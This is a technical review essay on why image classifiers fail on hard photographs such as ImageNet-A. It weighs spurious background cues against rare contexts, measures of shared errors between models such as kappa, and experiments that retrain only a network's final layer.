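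On CelebA, worst-group error was above 50% for networks of every size trained on the full set. The team then cut each of the four groups to 1,387 portraits, discarding over 96% of the data, and a large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%. The network improved on blond men, the hardest group, without any additional portraits of them, so in this dataset too few examples cannot be the only reason they were hard to classify.

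Average error was higher after the cut, at 11.1% compared with 4.6% for the best network trained on everything. This is expected if the discarded correlation was useful. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a regression model that relying on a spurious cue can improve performance on data like the training data.

Sagawa and colleagues also tested whether the rare groups' small share of the training data explained the errors. They kept all the pictures but gave the rare groups more weight, so that each group counted equally in training. This was not enough for large networks, which still had a worst-group error above 60% on CelebA and at least 42% on Waterbirds.

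Their explanation is that a large network can memorise individual pictures by their incidental details, and that training favours the solution that memorises the fewest. In the cow and camel example, let $N$ be the number of pictures, $p$ the share in which the background matches the class, and $s$ the share in which the visible shape identifies it. The number of pictures left to memorise is

$$N(1-p)\ \text{ when relying on background} \qquad\text{and}\qquad N(1-s)\ \text{ when relying on shape}$$

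If $s$ is 85%, the network trained on the original table has to memorise 100 pictures with the background rule and 300 with the shape rule, so it uses the background. After the cut, the numbers are 100 and 30, so it uses shape. Multiplying every cell of the original table by ten gives 1,000 and 3,000, so it uses the background again. Giving the rare pictures extra weight changes none of these counts. Sagawa and colleagues prove a result of this kind only for linear classifiers, and only when matching pictures outnumber the exceptions by at least 2,000 to one.

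### A close match to the cow and camel table

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, repeated the comparison with ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. (The lead author later led the work on ImageNet-X.) The table gives accuracy on the worst group:

| Training pictures | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 85.5% |
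| Classes cut to equal size | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Groups cut to equal size | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| All, with each group sampled equally often | 84.3% | 87.6% |

Two of the Waterbirds results come very close to the ideal experiment. Cutting the larger class to the size of the smaller one leaves about 1,057 birds of each class on the matching background and 56 on the other, which is almost the cow and camel table. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves 56 birds of each class on each background. Worst-group accuracy was 6.7 points higher with the second training set, although it had only a tenth as many pictures and no additional rare ones.

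The gains over training on all the pictures were much smaller than in the earlier experiments. This is likely partly because Idrissi and colleagues chose each method's settings, including when to stop training, by its worst-group accuracy on a separate labelled set, which already selects against networks that rely on the cue. When they considered only long training runs with weak regularisation (limits on the size of the weights), worst-group accuracy over four datasets fell by 9.4 points for ordinary training but only 1.5 points for training on groups of equal size.

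Pretraining also limited the harm from cutting the training set to 224 pictures, because the network had already learned useful features from ImageNet's many birds. A network trained from scratch on so few pictures would probably do badly on every group.

Cutting the data to make groups equal in size can fail to help even when a shortcut exists. MultiNLI, one of the text datasets Idrissi and colleagues used, has a cue that is useful for only a small share of examples. Equalizing the groups raised worst-group accuracy only from 67.6% to 68.9%, and the researchers suggest that the loss of data cancelled the benefit. ImageNet's backgrounds are also only loosely associated with its classes, so if a similar cut failed to help there, that wouldn't rule out shortcuts.

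### More data, or different data

The closest test of the second change runs it in reverse. Training on a random tenth of a dataset divides every cell by about ten and leaves the correlation as it was. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, cite earlier experiments of this kind, which measured effective robustness:

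$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{new}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}})$$

Here $\beta$ is the accuracy on the new test set predicted from a model's ImageNet accuracy, using the trend among ordinary ImageNet models. For example, most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNet-v2, while CLIP loses about 6, so CLIP's effective robustness there is roughly 6 points.

Random subsampling lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so additional data of the same kind helps on the shifted pictures only about as much as a model's better ImageNet accuracy would predict. This fits the frequency trend found for CLIP, which predicts about the same gain for rare and common concepts, so it isn't clear evidence against rarity. Accuracy on the shifted pictures also rose with more data, as the rarity explanation predicts. The result therefore doesn't favour either explanation by much.

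Fang and colleagues tested why CLIP is more robust than ImageNet models. They found the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one network on the pictures with their captions and another on the pictures with their class labels. The network trained with captions was no more robust. They then took about 15 million pictures from Flickr, pretrained a network on the pictures alone, and fine-tuned it with labels found by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on the same pictures. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its mix of training pictures.

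That conclusion is compatible with both explanations. Switching from ImageNet to Flickr changes every cell of the table at once. The new pictures may have weaker links between objects and backgrounds, or more examples of unusual pairings, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

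The experiment also shows little about ImageNet-A. Fang and colleagues left that dataset out of some comparisons because the way its images were filtered bends the trend line. The networks trained on ImageNet pictures with captions scored between 2.2% and 3.0% on it, too close to chance to reveal much.

### Correlation shift and diversity shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, define two kinds of difference between training and test data. Correlation shift means that a cue such as sand appears in both but goes with different classes. Diversity shift means that a cue appears in only one of them. If $p$ describes the training data, $q$ the test data, and $z$ the features that don't determine the class, the two measures are

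$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{2}\int_{S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac{1}{2}\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

where $S$ contains the features found in only one dataset and $T$ those found in both. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the training data are the original cows and camels, and the test set has equal numbers in all four cells. Grass and sand appear in both sets, so the diversity shift is 0. The correlation shift is 0.45, because each background goes with its usual class 95% of the time in training and 50% in the test. If the test pictures were all taken on snow, the correlation shift would be 0 and the diversity shift 1. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), which still uses this distinction, attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable that affects both the cue and the class. Here that variable could be climate, since deserts have both sand and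 camels.

But diversity shift isn't quite the same as rarity. It covers contexts that are missing from the training data, so a context with 50 training pictures counts as present. Multiplying the number of pictures in every cell by ten changes neither measure.

Ye and colleagues did apply the measures to natural photographs, including ImageNet-A:

| Test data | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
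|---|---|---|
| Animals at new camera-trap locations | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| NICO, animals and vehicles in labelled settings | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that ImageNet-A hardly differs from ImageNet in either respect, while ImageNet-v2, which researchers built to resemble ImageNet closely, differs a lot. That is hard to believe, given how far accuracy falls on ImageNet-A.

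The problem is probably in the estimation. The team trained a network to tell the two datasets apart, reduced each picture to eight features, and estimated how those features were distributed within each class. ImageNet-v2 has only ten pictures per class, so its high value could be partly noise. The uncertainty for ImageNet-A, 0.05, is nearly as large as the estimate. These figures are therefore poor evidence about either explanation.

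NICO is more useful for running the ideal experiment, because its photographs are unedited and people have labelled their settings. In one of Ye and colleagues' training sets, 400 animals are on grass and 10 on snow, while 400 vehicles are on snow and 10 on grass. Researchers could easily cut these four groups to equal size or shrink them all by the same factor.

### Four ways for groups to differ

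Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use a wider scheme. They split a picture into core features, which belong to the object, and attributes $a$, such as the background. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is evidence from the object, the second is evidence from its attributes, and the third is the frequency of the class. A spurious correlation distorts the second factor, because the attribute favours one class in training but not in the test data. Class imbalance distorts the third. The scheme also includes attribute imbalance, where some attributes are much rarer than others, and attribute generalisation, where the test data include attributes missing from training.

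Attribute imbalance suggests a cleaner experiment than either of the two changes. The cow pictures stay the same, but 950 of the camels are now on grass and 50 on sand. The training set still has 2,000 pictures, 50 of them cows on sand, but sand no longer indicates a camel. Any gain in accuracy on cows on sand must therefore come from what the network has learned about camels. The shortcut explanation predicts a large gain, while an explanation based on the rare pairing predicts none. Sand also becomes rarer, falling from 1,000 pictures to 100, so if rare contexts were the problem, accuracy should fall.

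Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets. In one experiment, they kept a network's features and retrained only its final layer on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points on datasets with mainly spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on those with class imbalance. It didn't change where some attributes were rare (attribute imbalance), and it fell by 0.4 points where some were missing from the training data (attribute generalisation). This is good evidence that spurious correlations are a different problem from rare or missing attributes.

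Some of the datasets consist of natural photographs, but they don't include ImageNet-A. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs with a spurious correlation, the best method raised worst-group accuracy from 82.1% with ordinary training to 85.1%. On Waterbirds, where birds are pasted onto backgrounds, the best method raised it from 69.1% to 89.0%. Remedies that do well on artificial pictures may therefore help much less with photographs.

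### How rarity can create shortcuts

The two causes can also work together. In a simulation by Sagawa and colleagues, making the networks larger raised worst-group error only when exceptions were scarce and the spurious cue was informative enough relative to the core features. When the groups were the same size, larger networks did better on every group. If an error needs both conditions, removing either one prevents it, so the error can't be divided into percentages caused by each.

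Rarity can itself produce the misleading correlation. Suppose that 80% of speedboat photographs show open sea. If a training set has five speedboats, the chance that all of them are at sea is $0.8^5$, or 33%. With 50 speedboats, it is about one in 70,000. A network trained on a few examples can easily find a background that has no exceptions in its training set. Collecting ten times as much data would make speedboats less rare and also weaken the shortcut.

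In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-100, in which all classes are equally common, and another on a version in which some classes have few pictures. For each test picture, they compared heatmaps of the regions that supported the correct class. The two networks' heatmaps were very similar for common classes and much less so for rare ones. They interpret this as evidence that the second network relied more on shortcuts in the rare classes.

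But the comparison doesn't measure how much of the evidence came from the background. A network with few examples of a class might produce different heatmaps just because it has learned the class badly. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that confusion between classes and random variation in training could also change the heatmaps, and that the first network's heatmaps may not be correct.

They also developed a remedy, which trains the network to produce heatmaps for rare classes that resemble the more compact ones it produces for common classes. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, adding the remedy to five existing methods raised accuracy on the rarest classes by 1.4 to 3.8 points and changed accuracy on common classes by at most about one point. This fits their account, but the remedy applies only to classes with fewer than 100 pictures, so those classes would probably gain more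 whatever the reason it works.

ImageNet-A contains no rare classes, so these results apply to it only by analogy. Lynxes are common in ImageNet, but if only three training pictures showed one on something man-made, a network could still learn that man-made surroundings make the label "lynx" less likely.

### What is missing for ImageNet-A

Nobody seems to have counted how often each class appears in each setting in ImageNet's training pictures. ImageNet-X covers only a small part of the training set, and its factors don't record whether a picture shows a bridge or a forest. Without such counts, researchers can't tell whether a lynx on a wooden bridge is hard to classify because the training set has few pictures like it or because it has many pictures of park benches on similar planks.

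Researchers could use the counts to find two groups of photographs. The first would be rare but not misleading, such as an animal against an unusual background that isn't associated with any other class. The second would be misleading but not rare, with an object in a setting that usually contains something else, even though the training set has many examples of that object there. Errors that were common only in the first group would favour rarity as the explanation, while errors common only in the second would favour shortcuts. The objects in both groups would need to be similar in size, because small objects are hard to classify for other reasons.

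Retraining on a changed version of ImageNet would give better evidence. But a network trained on ImageNet cut to a few pictures per cell would probably score little above chance on ImageNet-A, so unfiltered photographs from the same websites would make a better test set.

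## Whether different models fail on the same photographs

A classifier may fail on a photograph because of some accident in its training, or because of something many classifiers share. If many separately trained models fail on the same photographs, an accident is unlikely to be the explanation. But any two models that are often wrong will sometimes be wrong on the same photographs by chance, so a measure of shared errors has to allow for this.

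### Error consistency

Suppose that two models each classify 70% of a set of images correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 49% of the images (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong on 9% (0.3 × 0.3). They would therefore agree on 58% by chance, where agreeing means only that both are right or both are wrong. Error consistency, or kappa, compares the observed agreement with this chance level:

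$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}$$

If the two models agree on 87.4% of the images and chance predicts 58%, kappa is (0.874 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.70. Kappa is 1 if the models err on exactly the same images, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa for two equally accurate models as a rate of copying. If the second model copied the first one's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images and was right or wrong independently on the rest, kappa would equal that share. In the example, the second model errs on 79% of the images that the first gets wrong, compared with 30% by chance.

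Kappa is harder to interpret when the models' accuracies differ. A model with 90% accuracy and one with 70% must disagree on at least 20% of the images, so their kappa cannot exceed 0.41, even if the better model correctly classifies every image that the weaker one does.

### Why kappa says little about ImageNet-A

Two models that each score 2% on ImageNet-A must both be right or both be wrong on at least 96% of the photographs, because each gets so few right. Chance would produce almost the same agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues' retrained ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 each got about 162 of the 7,500 photographs right, so their kappa would depend entirely on how many of those photographs were the same. Between the retrained ResNet-50 and DeiT-base, which scored 28.2%, kappa could be at most 0.11. If one model gets nothing right, kappa is zero. A low kappa on this dataset could therefore make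 models look independent even when they share most of their errors.

The networks used to select ImageNet-A's photographs got all of them wrong, so a new model's error rate on the dataset shows how often it fails on the same photographs as those networks.

Neither measure accounts for which wrong label a model gives. If one network labels the lynx on the bridge "park bench" and another labels it "candle", they probably relied on different cues. If both label it "park bench", a shared cue is more likely, though the labels could still come from different parts of the picture. Two models choosing at random from the 199 wrong labels would match only 0.5% of the time, but the real baseline is higher because some confusions are much more common than others.

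### Transfer across seeds, architectures and training recipes

The table shows how many of the filtering networks' errors other networks repeat:

| Network | Main difference from the filtering networks | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | New random seed | 2.17% | 98% |
| ResNeXt-50 | Filters divided into groups | 4.81% | 95% |
| ResNet-152 | Three times as many layers | 6.1% | 94% |
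| ResNet-50 with CutMix | Training recipe | 7.3% | 93% |
| ResNet-50 with Res2Net blocks | Design of each block | 14.59% | 85% |
| DeiT-small | Transformer, with a different recipe | 19.0% | 81% |
| DeiT-base | The same, but larger | 28.2% | 72% |

Ordinary classifiers err on 10% or less of ImageNet's own pictures of these classes, so even an error rate of 72% is very high, although the filter tends to select photographs that are hard for most models. The random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training pictures, makes almost no difference, so the errors are not accidents of one training run.

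Changing the blocks inside ResNet-50 helped more than changing its training recipe, though a small rise in ordinary accuracy could again explain the gain. DeiT-small has about as many weights as the Res2Net version of ResNet-50 and scores 4.4 points higher. But its training includes Mixup, which alone added 4.4 points to ResNet-50. Combining changes doesn't always give the sum of their separate gains, so the comparison is rough. Still, it gives little reason to think that the transformer architecture alone avoids ResNet-50's errors.

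The large CLIP model that scored 71.28% on the full photographs repeats only 29% of ResNet-50's errors. The two models differ in design, size, training objective and training data, so CLIP's score doesn't show which of these differences matters.

### Shared errors on ordinary pictures

Kappa works better on ImageNet's validation set, where most models are right about 70 to 80% of the time. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models, or 2,145 pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures. Independent errors would have produced 62%.

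Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, measured how often the weaker model of a pair is right where the stronger one is wrong. This happened on less than 9% of pictures for every pair, and for 76% of pairs it happened on less than 5%. So the stronger model mostly keeps the weaker model's correct answers and adds new ones.

They prove that if models have this ordering and the shift in the data is limited, their accuracies on two test sets must lie near a straight line. The shift is limited if each pattern of success, such as "the two better models are right and the weakest is wrong", is about as common in both sets. For three perfectly ordered models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and a shift the size of the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-v2, the middle model can be at most 5.5 points off the line through the other two. In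 an example where the three models err independently, it is 16.3 points off. ImageNet-A doesn't meet the condition on the shift, because its filter removes every pattern in which ResNet-50 is right. This is consistent with the bend in accuracies at ResNet-50's level.

### Trivial and impossible pictures

Meding's team tried to find out what makes two networks make different errors. They trained a ResNet-18 and a series of variants, usually changing one thing at a time: the starting weights, the order of the pictures, the optimiser, the batch size or the learning rate. Some variants differed only because of tiny random variations in the graphics card's arithmetic. The team also trained a DenseNet-121, and two networks on separate halves of ImageNet.

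Kappa between two networks was about 0.7 whatever differed between their training runs. Changing the architecture to DenseNet-121 made about as much difference as the randomness in the arithmetic, so 0.7 may be close to the most that two training runs of this kind can reach. On average, 12.4% of a single network's validation answers switched between right and wrong from one pass through the training data to the next. That is close to the difference between two networks with 69% accuracy and a kappa of 0.7, where one is right and the other wrong on about 12.8% of images. The comparison is rough, because the average includes early training, when answers probably change more.

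Thirteen of these networks were all correct on the same 48.2% of the validation pictures and all wrong on another 14.3%. If their errors were independent, thirteen networks with 69% accuracy would all be correct on less than 1% of the pictures and all wrong on practically none.

Meding's team then compared 11 very different models, including a vision transformer, CLIP, a recurrent network, a BagNet (which uses only small patches) and a ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures. The team called a picture "trivial" if at least ten models classified it correctly and "impossible" if at least ten got it wrong. Trivial pictures made up 46.0% of the total and impossible ones 11.5%. When the team removed both groups, kappa on the remaining pictures fell sharply, in many cases to nearly zero.

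The team concludes that the easy and hard pictures had hidden real differences between the models. This is reasonable, but removing those pictures also lowers kappa because they were chosen using the same models' answers. With only two models, removing every picture that both got right or both got wrong would leave only disagreements. The effect is weaker with 11 models, but a kappa near zero on the remaining pictures doesn't prove that the models use unrelated cues.

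People can often tell which pictures are hard for networks. Nine people were shown pairs of pictures, one trivial and one impossible, and picked out the impossible one 81.4% of the time. In a second experiment, eight people described 300 pictures. The models averaged 64% accuracy on pictures with a clear main category of object and 37% on those without one. They averaged 61% when the objects looked normal and 34% when their size, position or viewpoint was very odd.

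Some ordinary ImageNet pictures are impossible partly because they contain several kinds of object. This can't explain much about failures on ImageNet-A, because its collectors looked for photographs that clearly show one class. Objects shown in unusual ways could cause failures in both datasets.

### Which changes in training diversify errors

Most of the models in these studies learned from ImageNet's labels. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared a wider range with one base ResNet-50. They restricted the main comparison to models with 74 to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, so differences in accuracy hardly affect the results. They report $D$, the share of pictures that only one of the two models gets right. If $E$ is the share expected from independent models, kappa is $1-D/E$, which gives the last column:

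| Compared with the base ResNet-50 | What changed | Only one model right | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random seed | 8.5% | 0.77 |
| DenseNet-121 | Architecture | 10.8% | 0.71 |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 14.7% | 0.60 |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 12.8% | 0.65 |
| Smaller CLIP, final layer trained on ImageNet | Objective and data | 16.9% | 0.54 |
| Larger CLIP, zero-shot | Objective and data | 21.4% | 0.41 |
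| ALIGN, zero-shot | Objective and data | 23.0% | 0.37 |

(SimCLR learns from ImageNet pictures without their labels before fine-tuning. ALIGN, like CLIP, learns from web pictures and their text.)

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues conclude that models' errors become less alike as their training methods diverge. The trend is clear but doesn't hold for every model, since switching to a vision transformer changed the errors more than SimCLR's objective did. Models trained on web data produced the largest differences. ALIGN misclassifies 53% of the pictures that the base ResNet-50 gets wrong, compared with 82% for a ResNet-50 trained with a new seed and about 24% expected by chance. On 11% of all pictures, ALIGN is right and the slightly more accurate ResNet-50 is wrong, a larger share than Mania and Sra found for any of their pairs.

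These differences make it useful to combine models. ResNet-50 and ALIGN each score below 77% alone, but combining their predictions gives 83.4% accuracy. Combining two ResNet-50s gives only 77.3%. A CLIP model does better than ResNet-50 on human-made objects but worse on nature.

CLIP and ALIGN change both the objective and the data, but two other results from Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's labels matter too. The smaller CLIP model has a kappa of 0.54 with ResNet-50 when its final layer is trained on ImageNet, but only 0.38 when it classifies zero-shot. BiT, a convolutional network trained on a huge private set of labelled pictures, has a kappa of 0.51 with ResNet-50 after fine-tuning on ImageNet and 0.34 without it. The versions without ImageNet training are less accurate, which limits the highest kappa they could reach, but only to 0.70 and 0.75.

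BiT learned from labels rather than captions, so a model can make very different errors from ResNet-50 without CLIP's training objective. Training on ImageNet seems to make models' errors more alike. It might teach them the same spurious cues, or just where ImageNet's labellers drew the line between similar classes.

### Comparisons with people

If models fail on the same pictures as people, the pictures may be hard to see. Most direct comparisons of models and people use distorted pictures in 16 broad categories, such as "bird" and "chair", because people make too few mistakes on clear pictures to compare.

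Klein and colleagues reanalysed a well-known set of such comparisons, with 52 models and usually four to six people per experiment. People agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them. This gap remained after the team calculated confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty in each value, but many differences between models did not. Each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

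Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per person or model and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. With 400 trials, a 95% confidence interval for kappa can be about 0.2 wide. Intervals are much narrower when models are compared on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, so this uncertainty matters less there.

A model can also match or exceed human accuracy without making human-like errors. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tested 19 people on unusual distortions, such as pictures rebuilt from tiny tiles, and found that the best models now match or outperform the best people. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on filled silhouettes. Of these, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of the 34 were as consistent with people in their errors as people were with each other. The test had only 80 silhouettes,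 so the count of four is quite uncertain.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, also compared the wrong labels that models and people chose. Kappa was generally higher between two people than between a model and a person. On moderately distorted pictures, however, several models chose the same wrong label as a person nearly as often as another person did. The paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other on whether convolutional networks or vision transformers are closer to people.

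Some of the gap may come from how researchers run the test. In the experiments behind the usual benchmark, people see each picture for only a fifth of a second. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, point out that human vision is less sensitive to fine detail when a picture appears so briefly. When they blurred the pictures before giving them to a large CLIP model, its average kappa with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37. Blurring can also bring a model's accuracy closer to people's, which raises the highest kappa it can reach.

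These results don't show how human errors on ImageNet-A compare with those of models. The two volunteers who labelled 600 cropped photographs from it are too few to answer this. A better study would have more people label the full photographs and compare their errors with those of a model such as the large CLIP, whose accuracy of about 71% is neither very low nor very high. People's estimated accuracy of 90% would still limit the values kappa could take.

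### From shared errors to a shared cause

It is tempting to conclude that models which fail on the same photographs have learned the same bad habits, such as relying on backgrounds. But kappa can be high without any such habit. Suppose that two equally accurate models err independently on any given image, and that each has the same chance $q$ of error on it. Then

$$\kappa=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}$$

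where $\bar q$ is the average of $q$ over the images and $\operatorname{Var}(q)$ is its variance. Take the earlier invented set of 100 hard images, with a 0.9 chance of error, and 900 easy ones, with a 0.05 chance. Kappa is 0.56. It shows that both models find the same images hard, but not why.

Meding's team trained networks to sort pictures of pure random noise into 100 classes that differed only in how strong the noise was. Neighbouring classes overlap, so even a perfect classifier would make mistakes. The networks agreed with one another about as much as on ImageNet, although the pictures contained no objects or backgrounds.

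Wrong labels can also produce agreement. Suppose 12% of labels are wrong, two models always count as wrong on those pictures, and they err independently on 20% of the others. Their kappa is then 0.32. Meding's team checked for label errors automatically and concluded that they explain few of the impossible pictures. But Volkov and colleagues later judged about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels to be incorrect, so wrong labels may matter more than the team thought.

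These alternatives are less convincing for ImageNet-A. An estimated 6% of its photographs at most have wrong labels, too few to explain why a retrained ResNet-50 repeats 98% of the errors. The photographs also can't be hard in the way that overlapping noise is, because people get about 90% of them right. The difficulty must come from the networks, their training data or the way the networks shrink each picture.

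Shared training data is the strongest alternative to a shared learning bias as an explanation for why models make the same errors. Networks trained on separate halves of ImageNet agreed as much as the others, so the shared errors don't depend on particular training pictures. But both halves would show hummingbirds at feeders, and any learner that uses reliable cues might learn to associate the two. Models trained on web data agreed less, which fits the training-data explanation, although those models also differ in other ways. ImageNet-X found similar weaknesses across models, but either explanation could account for them.

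Researchers could separate the two by training one network on ImageNet and another of the same design on a collection with different associations between objects and settings, then comparing their wrong labels on ImageNet-A. If the data are responsible, each network's wrong labels should match the associations in its own training collection. When both networks give the same wrong label, researchers could edit the suspected cue out of the photograph to test whether it causes both errors.

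## What the errors reveal about learned features

When a network labels a lynx on a wooden bridge "park bench", it is tempting to conclude that it never learned what a lynx looks like. But at least four different things could be happening inside a network that gives this answer:

| What is happening | How to test for it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing: no feature responds to lynxes | Train a probe to pick out lynxes in ordinary pictures | The probe fails |
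| Inactive: a lynx feature exists, but this photograph doesn't activate it | Apply a working probe to the photograph, then to versions with the animal enlarged, turned or recoloured | The probe misses the lynx at first and detects it after an edit |
| Outweighed: the feature is active, but the final layer favours the evidence for "park bench" | Keep the features and retrain only the final layer, on pictures whose surroundings don't predict the class | The answer changes to "lynx" |
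| Lost in pooling: the feature is active in part of the picture, but averaging dilutes it | Keep the features and the final layer, and change only how much each position counts | The answer changes to "lynx" |

Most of these probes are linear probes, which add a single new layer to a fixed network.

### Errors that fit more than one description

In the earlier example, the lynx covers 3 of ResNet-50's 49 positions, and weak evidence from the planks at the other 46 outweighs strong evidence for "lynx". Either halving the weight on planks or using each feature's highest value instead of its average corrects the answer. The lynx feature is thus both outweighed by the planks and diluted by averaging. The two fixes have different drawbacks, because halving the weight on planks also lowers the score of every real park bench.

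The distinction between a missing feature and an inactive one is also unclear. Standard classifiers get about 90% of ordinary pictures of ImageNet-A's classes right, so they almost certainly have some features for lynxes. They may lack a feature for a lynx seen from behind, but we could equally say that their lynx feature doesn't respond to rear views.

ResNet-50 recognised about a quarter of the objects in ImageNet-A once volunteers had cropped the photographs, so it had usable features for most of the ones it recognised. But cropping enlarges the object, removes competing evidence and makes the object fill more positions, so the result doesn't show whether those features were inactive, outweighed or diluted in the original photographs.

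Predictions at single positions can also mislead. If the prediction at each of the 49 positions were chosen at random from 200 classes, at least one would be correct 22% of the time. Predictions of "lynx" at a few positions are therefore weak evidence that the network detected the animal.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether networks that rely on spurious cues have also learned the core features. They trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird to different degrees. They then measured accuracy on the worst group, both on the usual test pictures and with the birds on plain grey:

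| Training pictures with a matching background | Usual test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The third network's bird features were present and active. It did worse than chance on its worst group, but it recognised the same kinds of bird almost perfectly once the conflicting background was removed.

The team's remedy, deep feature reweighting, discards the final layer and trains a new one on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. If $\mathbf{f}(x)$ is the fixed list of features for picture $x$, the new weights $W$ and constants $\mathbf{b}$ minimise

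$$\sum_{(x,y)}\text{loss}\big(W\mathbf{f}(x)+\mathbf{b},\,y\big)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_1$$

The last term penalises large weights and pushes those on unhelpful features to zero. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on the standard Waterbirds set and from 46.9% to 88.3% on the CelebA portraits.

Kirichenko and colleagues also revisited the experiments in which networks ignored a photograph or drawing beneath a simple handwritten digit. When the digit always matched the class in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A probe could still tell apart the two kinds of item in the lower half when these were other digits or clothes. When they were cars and trucks, the probe worked well only if the digit didn't match the class in at least 1% of the training pictures. A network can therefore score 0% even though it has learned a feature well, but a perfectly reliable simple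 cue can also prevent it from learning a harder feature properly.

The Waterbirds results depend partly on what the network learned beforehand. Those ResNet-50s were pretrained on ImageNet, which has many classes of bird. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) started a smaller ResNet-18 from random weights. Retraining its last layer brought worst-group accuracy to only 73.3%, compared with 67.4% for ordinary training. Other settings also differed, but a new last layer can't supply bird features that the network never learned.

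### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet networks

Kirichenko and colleagues then applied the method to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using the nine broad classes of ImageNet-9. For comparison, they trained a new final layer on the unedited pictures. With that layer, the network scored 92% on objects against black but 86% on objects with random backgrounds, so it had usable features for some objects that it misclassified on a conflicting background.

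Training the final layer on pictures with random backgrounds reduced the share of test pictures for which the network named the background's class instead of the object's from 14.8% to 11.2%. Reweighting existing features therefore removed about a quarter of these errors. The features needed to correct the rest may be diluted, inactive or missing, or the final layer's weights may still not be optimal.

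The results for texture are similar. The team retrained the final layer on pictures repainted in the style of artworks, alone or together with ordinary ones:

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Last layer retrained on repainted pictures | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Last layer retrained on both kinds | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network trained on repainted pictures | 81.4% | 60.3% |

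Retraining the last layer raised shape bias only about a fifth as much as training the whole network on repainted pictures. The standard network therefore has some shape information that its last layer underuses, but most of the difference seems to require other features.

None of these experiments used ImageNet-A. The closest evidence is that Hendrycks and colleagues tried to fine-tune a ResNet-50 on part of the set and failed. This weakly suggests that the errors have causes beyond a few misplaced weights in the final layer.

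### Where retraining the last layer fails

The method needs the right pictures as well as the right features. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why it sometimes works even on data that are not fully balanced. Their measurements didn't support their first hypothesis, that the features of the training pictures bunch together around class averages during training while those of new pictures don't. They found that retraining helped when the new pictures were better balanced than the original ones, and didn't help when they had the same imbalance. A failed retraining therefore doesn't prove that a feature is missing, because the new pictures may contain the same spurious link.

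Successful retraining of the final layer can also be misleading. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied photographs of skin lesions in which 46% of the benign training cases, and none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch stuck to the skin. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%. But some of the features that the new layer kept responded to the lesion when it was alone and to the patch when there was one, and changing the final layer's weights cannot separate these two responses within a feature.

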